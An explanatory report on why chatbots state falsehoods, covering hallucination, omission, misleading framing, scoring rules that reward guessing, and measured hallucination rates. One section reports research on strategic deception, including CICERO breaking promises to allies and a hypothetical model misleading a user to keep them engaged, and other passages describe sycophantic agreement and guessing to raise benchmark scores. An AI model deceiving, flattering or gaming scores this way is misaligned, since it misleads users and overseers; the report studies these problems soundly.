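# Hallucination, omission and deliberate manipulation in chatbot answers, and how to check them

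## How a chatbot answers, and the ways an answer can mislead

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text how text tends to continue. People use them to look up facts, summarise documents and get advice. Many of the answers are correct, but some leave the reader with a false belief. "Misleading output" means any such answer, whatever the cause.

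The most familiar kind of misleading answer is the hallucination. This is a plausible statement that is false or unsupported, with no evidence that the model produced it to mislead. An answer can also mislead by leaving out a warning, or by arranging true statements so that the reader draws the wrong conclusion.

### From training text to answer

Developers first collect text, much of it from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the software handles as numbers. They then train a neural network to predict the next token. After each prediction, the training software compares the result with the real text and adjusts the network's internal settings, called parameters, to make the real token a little more probable. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (Pantsar and Fabry, *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, 2024). This stage, called pre-training,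 favours likely continuations whether or not they are true.

In a second round of training, people compare answers, or another model scores them by written rules, and the training software shifts the model towards the kind of answer that scored well. Pantsar and Fabry say the aims are fluent language, factual accuracy, and the absence of harmful or biased content. However, a rating records only what the rater liked, and Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, cite evidence that human raters prefer answers that agree with them.

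The operator, the company or person who deploys the chatbot, then writes a system prompt. The model receives these standing instructions before every conversation, and the user usually can't see them. For example, a bank's system prompt might limit the chatbot to the bank's own products.

Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means that software fetches documents or web pages and gives them to the model before it answers. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, describe a typical arrangement, which they built to answer questions about scientific papers. Their software converts every sentence of the papers into a list of numbers, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, and does the same with the user's question. It picks out the twelve closest sentences, extracts key phrases from the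 best matches, adds those phrases to the question and searches again until it has sixty sentences. The sentences go to the model along with the question and an instruction to answer only from them and to cite them. The instruction did not always work. One answer cited page 13 of a ten-page article. (The model was a small one that could run on local machines, so the frequency of its errors is a poor guide to current products.)

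When a chatbot answers, the model's input is one long text containing the system prompt, any retrieved passages, the conversation so far and the new question. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The choice is often partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. The same process produces both true and false statements, partly for statistical reasons, and no step in it checks whether a finished sentence is true.

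A chatbot can also abstain, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Calibration is the match between a chatbot's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. If it is well calibrated, about eight in ten of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Müller and colleagues add that a model's internal probabilities can be reasonably well calibrated even if the user never sees them. An LLM judge is a second language model used to find faults in an answer. It is cheap to run, but it has the same kinds of failings as the model it judges, so people have to check its verdicts against their own before relying on it.

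### What is wrong with the text

Discussions of misleading answers often don't distinguish between what is wrong with the text, what standard it fails to meet, and why the chatbot produced it.

Fabrication adds false information, such as an event that never happened or a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Omission leaves out information the reader needs. In misleading framing, every statement is true, but their selection or wording leads the reader to a false conclusion.

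Omission can be hard to spot even for a careful reader. An expert who worked with Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. The answer gave a place and a year, and correctly reported that only 8 of 185 microphones had needed replacing. The expert judged it accurate but incomplete because it left out the main test, which produced most of the lessons that improved the array. A specialist in language models also noticed that something important was missing, but only the expert saw that the answer had the tests in the wrong order.

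The same team at first used "misleading" as a label for one type of error, but later dropped it because many different errors can mislead, and misleading someone is a consequence of an error. This is a good reason to distinguish an error in the text from its effect on the reader.

### The world or the document

Factuality is agreement with the world, and faithfulness is agreement with the document or prompt the chatbot was given. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, show how an answer can be factual without being faithful. Suppose a user supplies a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general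 knowledge questions might call it correct.

An answer can also be false when it has a source. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the generated answer above its search results, presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees that power computers. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) discusses the case.

Liu and colleagues propose to settle such cases by making the standard explicit. Whoever evaluates an answer should first specify a reference world *W*, which may be a document, a database or the real world, and a policy *P* for what wins when sources conflict. The evaluator then cuts the answer *y* into atomic claims, single statements that can be checked alone. Given the user's input *x*, each claim *c* counts as true, false or unknown. The answer hallucinates if at least one claim is false:

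∃ *c* ∈ *C*(*y*) such that *T*<sub>*W,P*</sub>(*x*, *c*) = false

Here *C*(*y*) is the set of claims in the answer, and the function *T* gives each claim its status. In one of their examples, a news article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations, but the summary reports that it exceeded them. With the article as the reference world, the revenue figure is true and the claim about expectations is false, so the summary contains a hallucination.

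The definition covers only the claims that an answer contains. An answer can omit a vital fact or frame true facts misleadingly and still pass, unless the evaluator also writes down what the answer implies. Omission is easier to identify when there is a source document, because the document fixes what there was to report. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) accordingly treats hallucination and omission together for systems that turn data into text.

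### Side effect or goal

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies misleading answers by their cause as well as by the faults in the text. In its example, a chatbot falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The same sentence could have any of three causes. The model may have lacked good information and produced a plausible claim. It may have had access to mixed evidence but agreed with the user because training had rewarded agreement. Or it may have had an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that would be served if the user thought well of the supplement.

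Shi and colleagues place the causes of misleading answers on a scale. At the behavioural end, misleading answers are side effects of training. At the strategic end, the model selects them because they advance an objective. To put a case at the strategic end, the researchers require evidence that the model pursues an objective, that it represents misleading someone as a way to advance that objective, and that it chose the output for that reason. The text of an answer can't provide this evidence on its own, so researchers have to vary the model's incentives or examine its internal workings.

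Shi and colleagues use "deception" for any output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs, with or without a goal. A narrower definition covers only false beliefs that serve a goal, so under it an ordinary hallucination is misleading but not deceptive.

Their classification also records what an answer misrepresents. Five of its seven objects can occur anywhere on the scale: facts about the world, the model's own certainty, its reasoning, its sources, and its capabilities. The other two, promises about future actions and statements of the model's objectives, apply only to strategic cases. CICERO, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, promised to support allies while it planned to attack them. Crossed with fabrication, omission and misleading framing (their term is "pragmatic distortion"), the objects form a grid. Some of its behavioural cells look like this:

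| What the answer misrepresents | Fabrication | Omission | Misleading framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | A historical event that never happened | Missing context | An accurate summary that plays up some findings and plays down others |
| The model's certainty | A confident answer with no basis | A gap in knowledge that the answer does not flag | A hedge placed where readers overlook it |
| Sources | A reference to a nonexistent paper | No notice that the model generated the text without looking anything up | An accurate quotation in support of a claim the paper does not support |
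| The model's capabilities | A report of using a tool that it never used | No mention of the date at which its training data ends | "I can help with medical questions", which is true but suggests more reliability than the model has |

Shi and colleagues used the grid to sort 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests of models. They report that every one tests fabrication, though their appendix lists AbstentionBench under omission alone. Only 18% test omission. Three cover misleading framing, but none as its main subject: WOLF, in which models play a game of hidden roles; ELEPHANT, which measures how far models validate a user's self-image; and PersuSafety, which covers unethical persuasion. Sorted by cause, 29 benchmarks concern behavioural cases, 20 concern strategic ones, and one is ambiguous.

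The paper uses "benchmark" loosely. Its list includes SelfCheckGPT, a method for detecting errors, and CICERO itself, so the percentages show only roughly where research effort has gone. Even so, the imbalance is too large to be explained by loose counting. An obvious explanation is that testing for omission requires someone to decide what the answer should have contained, and testing for framing requires someone to judge what readers would infer. Because of this imbalance, a chatbot could do well on most of these tests while regularly leaving out important facts.

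Some evidence suggests that users notice the neglected faults. Müller and colleagues had 193 people question chatbots and rate the answers on a scale from −1 to +1. The average rating was 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for the verifiability of sources, and only 0.09 for freedom from deceptive presentation. These ratings are impressions, since nobody checked the answers, and the sessions were designed to provoke hallucinations.

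### One medicine, three misleading answers

The leaflet for a fictional sleeping tablet describes a trial of 400 adults who initially took 45 minutes on average to fall asleep. The average fell to 36 minutes with the tablet and to 38 with a dummy pill. The leaflet also warns that one in fifty people who took the tablet sleepwalked, and that nobody should combine it with alcohol. A user gives the chatbot the leaflet and asks whether the tablet works and is safe.

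A fabricated answer might cite a large Swedish trial in which the tablet cured nine patients out of ten. No such trial exists, so the answer invents a source as well as misstating how well the tablet works. An incomplete answer might give the real figures and mention the sleepwalking but leave out the warning about drinking alcohol with the tablet. Every sentence in it would be true, but a user who didn't know to avoid alcohol could end up in hospital.

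The framed version is harder to catch. It repeats both warnings, but gives the tablet's effect as a one-fifth cut in the time to fall asleep and the dummy pill's as a saving of only seven minutes. Both figures are correct, but a fifth of 45 minutes is nine minutes, so the tablet beat the dummy pill by two minutes. Someone who checked each claim against the leaflet would catch the version with the Swedish trial but might well pass the other two. If the leaflet were out of date, even an answer faithful to it could be wrong about the medicine.

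Readers cannot tell the cause from the wording either. The odd comparison could come from advertising copy in the training text, from ratings that favoured cheerful answers, or from the system prompt of a pharmacy that sells the tablet. The last of these is hard to place on a scale from behavioural to strategic, because the goal is the operator's and the model may have none.

### The dispute over the word "hallucination"

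According to Liu and colleagues, researchers first used "hallucination" for machine translations that had nothing to do with the original sentence. The word comes from psychology, where it means perceiving something that isn't there. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) argues that the term fits because invented text, like a hallucination, is hard to tell from the real thing. Critics object that the word implies that a machine perceives the world, sometimes wrongly.

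"Confabulation" is the most common alternative. Clinicians use it for the false stories that some patients tell to fill gaps in memory, without meaning to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that a more careful metaphor can help both academics and the public understand these systems better. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026) prefers "confabulation" because a text model's errors involve no perception. This word has an implication too, that the model has a memory with gaps in it.

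Some philosophers prefer the term "bullshit", in the technical sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. On this view, the same process produces correct and false answers, without regard to whether they are true. This fits the training objective well, but it fits less well with the evidence, which Müller and colleagues review, that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty.

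Pantsar and Fabry reject all three words. They argue that a metaphor helps only if its source is clear in itself, resembles the target closely enough, and can be matched with it part by part. They discuss mistakes in terms of which outputs developers and users find desirable, and they prefer "issue" to "error" because the software is usually running as designed. The plainest term that fits this approach, "undesirable output", implies nothing about a mind, but it is very broad, since an ungrammatical or offensive answer is undesirable too.

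Changing the word would not by itself settle what researchers are counting, because they also define "confabulation" differently. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) reserves it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary. Its example is a model that, when asked the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the word for nearly the opposite. They repeat the question in other wordings and settings, and call the error a confabulation if no version brings out the right answer or an expression of doubt. If any version does either, they call the error a "semantic illusion", after the way people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know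 it was Noah. The sotorasib error is a semantic illusion by this test, because the model sometimes gives the right answer.

Kim and colleagues would keep "hallucination" as the general term but restrict it to confident errors, so that "I don't know" never counts as one. Current practice is looser. Some definitions collected in *AI Hallucinations* (2024) require confidence, while others require only that the input fails to support the text. Kim and colleagues examined papers from five leading conferences with "hallucination" in the title, and 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. All but one of the 24 first authors they surveyed from these papers agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said that their own work had done so.

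## Why chatbots state false things with confidence

In May 2025 researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model from China, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. They asked three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a two-part explanation for errors like this. First, pre-training leads a model to produce some false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true. Second, later training doesn't remove them all, partly because the standard tests of language models reward guessing. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

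### Why generating is at least as hard as judging

A model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know" or by only repeating passages from error-free training text. But either model would be bad at predicting new text, which is what pre-training is meant to teach. Kalai and colleagues therefore ask what errors to expect from a model that predicts text well.

Their answer rests on a comparison with an easier task, which is to look at a statement and judge whether it is valid. In their imaginary test, half of the statements come from the training text and are all valid. The other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If the probability is above a cut-off of 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible statements that are wrong, the verdict is "valid". Otherwise it is "error". The paper then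 proves that

err ≥ 2 · err<sub>iiv</sub> − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates a wrong statement.
- err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of statements it misjudges in the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and wrong statements among all the plausible ones.
- δ is |*p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*)|. Here *A* is the set of statements above the cut-off, *p̂*(*A*) is the total probability the model gives them, and *p*(*A*) is their total probability in the distribution that the training text comes from.

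The 2 comes from wrong statements making up half of the test. Suppose there are 1,000 wrong statements, so the cut-off is 0.001. If the model accepts one of them, its probability of generating that statement is above 0.001. The same statement makes up only 0.0005 of the test. So each mistake of this kind adds at least twice as much to err as to err<sub>iiv</sub>.

The other mistake is to reject a valid statement because the model gives it too little probability. If δ is small, the model assigns about the right total probability to statements below the cut-off. The valid ones together receive only a little of it, at most |*V*|/|*E*|, so the rest must go to wrong ones.

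The subtracted terms are small for birthdays. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong responses is 2/364, or about 0.005. If a model misjudges 15% of the statements and δ is 0.01, it must generate errors at least 28% of the time.

There is also a reason to expect a small δ after pre-training. If a model gave the statements in *A* too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such easy improvements.

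Language models rarely misspell words but often get dates wrong. Spelling follows patterns, so valid and invalid spellings are easy to tell apart, but birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares predicting birthdays to labelling photographs of pets with the day each pet was born. No algorithm could learn to do that, because nothing in the picture indicates the date.

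### Facts that appear once

For facts with no pattern behind them, Kalai and colleagues can say roughly how high the floor is. They imagine a set of questions whose answers are random and unrelated to one another. The training data consist of *N* examples, each pairing a question with its right answer or with "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by *N*. With a probability of at least 99%,

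err ≥ sr − 2 / min<sub>*c*</sub>|*E<sub>c</sub>*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − δ

where |*E<sub>c</sub>*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, and min<sub>*c*</sub> picks the question with the fewest.

If 20% of a billion training examples are birthdays that appear only once, the second term is again about 0.005, and so is the third. The model should then get at least 19% of such questions wrong, less δ. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 0.12 and the minimum error rate drops to about 8%, again less δ. The paper also proves that some well-calibrated model achieves an error rate of roughly sr, so with plenty of data the minimum is close to the best such a model can do.

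The best model in the proof memorises every answer it has seen, even once, so the claim is not that models get once-seen facts wrong. These singletons matter because they indicate how much the model has not seen. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net are the only ones of their species there, about a fifth of the next catches will probably belong to species new to the collector. Similarly, a high singleton rate means that many questions will concern facts missing from the training text. A model that matches its training text will answer those questions as often as the text answers similar ones, and its answers will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

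The result fits the observation that models rarely get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong, since both appear many times in the training data. It is less able to explain the invented references for which chatbots have been notorious. Books and articles tend to turn up in several places, such as journal sites and their authors' web pages, so one would expect few of them to be singletons. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

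"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also attributes some errors to a poor model. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D.

### Why guessing pays

After pre-training, developers try to train confident falsehoods out of the model. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models work against this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A random guess at a birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might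 give "I don't know" a lower mark than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks slightly higher, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

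The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, a guess scores *p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A guess at 60% confidence then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining is better. Under ordinary grading, the same guess averages +0.6.

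| Stated threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Value of a guess at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school examinations use them. The researchers add that the question should state the penalty, and that the main benchmarks should adopt this approach, since developers give less attention to special tests for hallucination.

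A later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tests this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with a simple method for reducing hallucination. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and if not, it abstained. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the question stated a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the method raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models improved as well. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, which is worse than if they had never answered.

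The experiment shows that the choice of scoring rule can decide whether a safeguard looks worthwhile. It doesn't show that scoring rules are the main reason chatbots still hallucinate, because nobody trained a model under the new rule to see whether it hallucinated less. OpenAI's own example also suggests the pressure to guess is limited, since the company released a model that abstains on half the questions and scores slightly lower as a result. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people seldom tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers.

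### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The theorems apply to base models, which have had only pre-training, so they don't show that every chatbot must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never would. It combines a calculator with a database of questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and answers "I don't know" to everything else. The first inequality implies that a system that makes no errors must have a large δ, which measures how far a model departs from its training text, wherever valid statements are hard to recognise. This isn't a defect in a chatbot, because its stated confidence can still match how often it is right.

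Other researchers have called hallucination inevitable, as Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli do in the title of *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). One argument is that some problems are too hard for any computer. For instance, no practical program can decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key. But a system can correctly answer "I don't know" when asked to do so, so difficulty doesn't force it to say something false.

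A better argument comes from two theoretical papers that Kalai and colleagues cite, one by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and the other by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas. They show that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. This is compatible with the database example, because a system that abstains gives up some of that range. Hallucination is therefore inevitable only for a system that has to answer everything. Kalai's earlier paper with Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), also limits its claim, in that case to calibrated models.

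OpenAI points out that it may be easier for a model to identify which questions to decline than to produce the right answers. A small model with no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

### Things that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested this ability with 62,411 invented terms and names. Software recombined pieces of real terms and names to produce inventions such as "levamisole dermatitis" and the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", then discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Since the remaining things presumably don't exist, any information a chatbot gives about them is a hallucination, and the only good response is to abstain. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each response abstained.

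Six fairly small open models answered questions about the whole set. They hallucinated on 16.2% of questions about whether a term existed and 33.4% of questions about what it meant. Rates varied widely between models, with Gemma 3 12B hallucinating on 73.3% of all questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 7.3%. Newer commercial models, tested on smaller samples, also hallucinated more often about meaning than about existence. Gemini 3.6 Flash did so on 42% of meaning questions and 6% of existence questions.

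Jung and Gonen attribute the gap mainly to presupposition, because asking what a term means implies that it exists. This can't be the whole explanation. Asking when a term originated implies its existence just as strongly, but Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on only 1% of those questions, compared with 14% of questions about whether the term existed. Jung and Gonen also suggest that questions about meaning allow many plausible answers, while questions about dates or places are more constrained. Both effects probably contribute.

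Larger models did not always hallucinate less. Within Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, the hallucination rate on the meaning of invented terms fell to 8% at 14 billion parameters but rose to 14% at 32 billion. Specialist training had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma hallucinated much less on invented medical terms than the general version, but a legal version of Mistral hallucinated more on invented legal terms than the model it was based on (90% against 64%).

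The models that declined most often on invented things also tended to decline more often on real, well-known ones, so abstaining often isn't a sign of good judgment. In a check of 64 responses that abstained, 17% contained a false claim about something related.

Few people ask about invented festivals, so the results matter mainly if they carry over to real but obscure subjects, and they seem to. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented things correlated at 0.78 with abstention on rare real ones, and at only 0.31 with abstention on common ones. However, web searches suggested that 4.6% of a sample of the "nonexistent" things might exist, although removing them didn't change the findings. The researchers also noticed that chatbots with web search often avoid the error because the search finds nothing. Search helps less with an obscure subject that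 the web covers badly.

### Questions with a false premise

"When did the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival begin?" is a false-premise question, which takes something untrue for granted while asking about something else. The earlier question about Moses and the ark is another. A direct answer accepts the false premise, so a good answer has to correct it.

Sometimes a question's premise contradicts itself. *HalluScore* (2026), a set of test questions, includes one that asks whether doctors recommend sunglasses if the sun rises at sunset. When a question about fasting had an impossible premise, some models ruled on whether fasting was permissible without addressing the premise.

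Even a correct answer can leave a false premise standing. *RefusalBench* (2025) asks for the population of "the Big Apple, the capital of Brazil", and supplies a passage which gives New York's population as 8.5 million. A chatbot that replies "8.5 million" has the figure right, but a reader who thought New York was in Brazil would go on thinking so. (A chatbot may also accept a false premise because training has taught it to agree with users, which is a different cause.)

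Requests can also contain false premises. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models programming tasks that were theoretically impossible or relied on software that doesn't exist. Of the hallucinated responses, 66% were confident fabrications. In others, the model pointed out a problem but attempted the task anyway. Such a warning can help a careful reader, but the code still won't work. These hedged responses made up 29% of hallucinations in the three models that hallucinated least, but only 4% in the two oldest models.

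### How a model recognises a name

Interpretability researchers at Anthropic studied the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. According to Sify's *AI hallucinations are a lie*, a press account, the model declines to answer by default because a pathway that leads to "I don't know" is active from the start. When the model processes a familiar name, internal signals for known people and things switch that pathway off, and the model can answer.

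The Anthropic researchers suspect that many hallucinations occur when the "known" signal mistakenly switches off the pathway that favours "I don't know". This could happen with a name that the model has met a few times without learning much about the person. The signal marks the name as familiar but supplies no facts. With the pathway off, the model continues with plausible details, such as a profession and a list of achievements.

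Models differ in how readily they decline to answer. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about people and projects, and found that some often declined when a name was little known, while others always wrote a confident biography.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They tested ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions, including some questions with no available answer. Just before the first word of each response, they took the score of the most likely opening for an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely opening for an abstention, such as "Unsure". If this margin is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

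The margin also helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. The models answered despite having some internal evidence that they should abstain.

To find out why, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component of the model and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Only a small share of the components, typically about 5%, mattered. Those in the earlier layers built up a preference for answering, while those in later layers pushed towards declining to answer, but often too weakly to reverse it. Making the later components even a thousand times stronger hardly reduced unsupported answers. A small separate program that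 read the signals from these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model itself at deciding when to answer.

This order is nearly the reverse of the one in Claude, where declining came first and recognition overrode it. The two studies used different models and methods, and Nguyen and colleagues tested unanswerable questions, not unfamiliar names. Models may not all share a single mechanism. In both accounts, though, a model invents an answer when the signals for abstaining are too weak.

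### When the model knows the facts

Abstaining helps when a model lacks knowledge, but some false answers have another cause. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a strong association from training can override details in the question. In one of their examples, a model must choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. The model may wrongly choose Einstein because his name and special relativity appear together so often in its training text.

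Their main test has 2,925 questions of this type. Each describes two similar scientists and adds one fact that rules one of them out. Without web search, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with little reasoning to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. (Gemini helped to write the questions, which may have favoured it.)

The researchers also asked about the deciding facts separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little reasoning, answered both side questions correctly in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. In each of the eight model settings, the model got both side questions wrong in at most 5.5% of its errors.

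A second test used 500 everyday choices in which the tempting option defeats the purpose. The researchers also discuss a similar question, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Error rates on the 500 choices ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. These errors are more mistakes in reasoning than invented facts, so calling them "hallucinations" stretches the usual meaning of the word.

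The evidence that models fail to use facts they have learned is stronger than the explanation for it. The mathematical argument assumes that the details of the question don't shift the balance between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Hu and colleagues also couldn't measure how often the associations occur in the companies' training text. They tested one simple version of the idea, that models tend to choose the more famous name, but every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. They conclude that particular associations, such as those between a person and a prize or an institution, draw models toward the wrong answer.

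When the question supplied the facts, in profiles of both scientists, DeepSeek's error rate without reasoning fell from 37.2% to 3.4%, and there were no errors in six of the eight settings.

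## How often chatbots get facts wrong

Published "hallucination rates" for language models range from about 1% to 60%. Some of that variation reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from the choice of questions and how the testers calculated the percentage. For example, DeepSeek made far fewer errors in the scientist test when the question supplied the facts, so how reliable a model appears can depend on the test.

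### What the rate is a share of

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience. The current version has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. Models answer in their own words and without tools such as web search, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

The results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* include three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so abstaining costs nothing, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. The hallucination rate leaves out the right answers altogether:

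hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between the two is the percentage wrong, which is about 12%. Fable 5.2 failed to give a right answer to 21% of the questions, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. (Artificial Analysis rounds its figures, so the exact rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

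Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of only 4%, but it also answers fewer questions correctly than its sister model, Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts Argon's accuracy at 48%, compared with 58% for Carbon, and its net score at 46. Argon was therefore wrong on about 2% of the questions, and it abstained or gave only a partial answer on about half.

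The same article gives Claude Opus 5.5 a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, from which the rest of its results can be calculated.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Net score | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 | 21% | 50% |
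| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 | 4% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Opus 5.5, yet its hallucination rate is higher. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so each right answer makes the denominator smaller. A model that knows a lot has few questions left that it can't answer, and if it guesses at most of those, its rate is high even though it makes few errors overall. The rate is therefore a good measure of what a model does when it lacks the answer, but not of how often a user will see a false one.

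Press reports often treat a hallucination rate as a share of all questions. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, says Carbon hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions, but the figure is a share of only the questions it did not answer correctly. If Fable 5.2's rate were a share of all questions, the model would get most of them wrong, but it actually gets about one in eight wrong.

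The choice between Fable 5.2 and Argon depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Out of 100 of these questions, Fable 5.2 would give about 31 more right answers than Argon and 10 more wrong ones. Argon is the better choice only if one wrong answer does more harm than about three right answers do good, which may well be true for drug doses but probably isn't for trivia.

A model can also easily achieve a low hallucination rate without knowing much. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate, at 1%.

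### Progress over a year

When Artificial Analysis launched its test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best net score was only slightly above zero. By the spring of 2026 the best score was 33, according to Artificial Analysis, and Fable 5.2 has since reached 67. The gain is larger than it looks, because in October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

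Models' factual knowledge has improved more than their tendency to answer "I don't know" when they lack the answer, though this varies by company. Claude 4.1 Opus had a hallucination rate of 48% in November 2025, about the same as Opus 5.5 today. Google's rate has fallen much more, from over three times the 28% of the best model at the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 4% with Argon.

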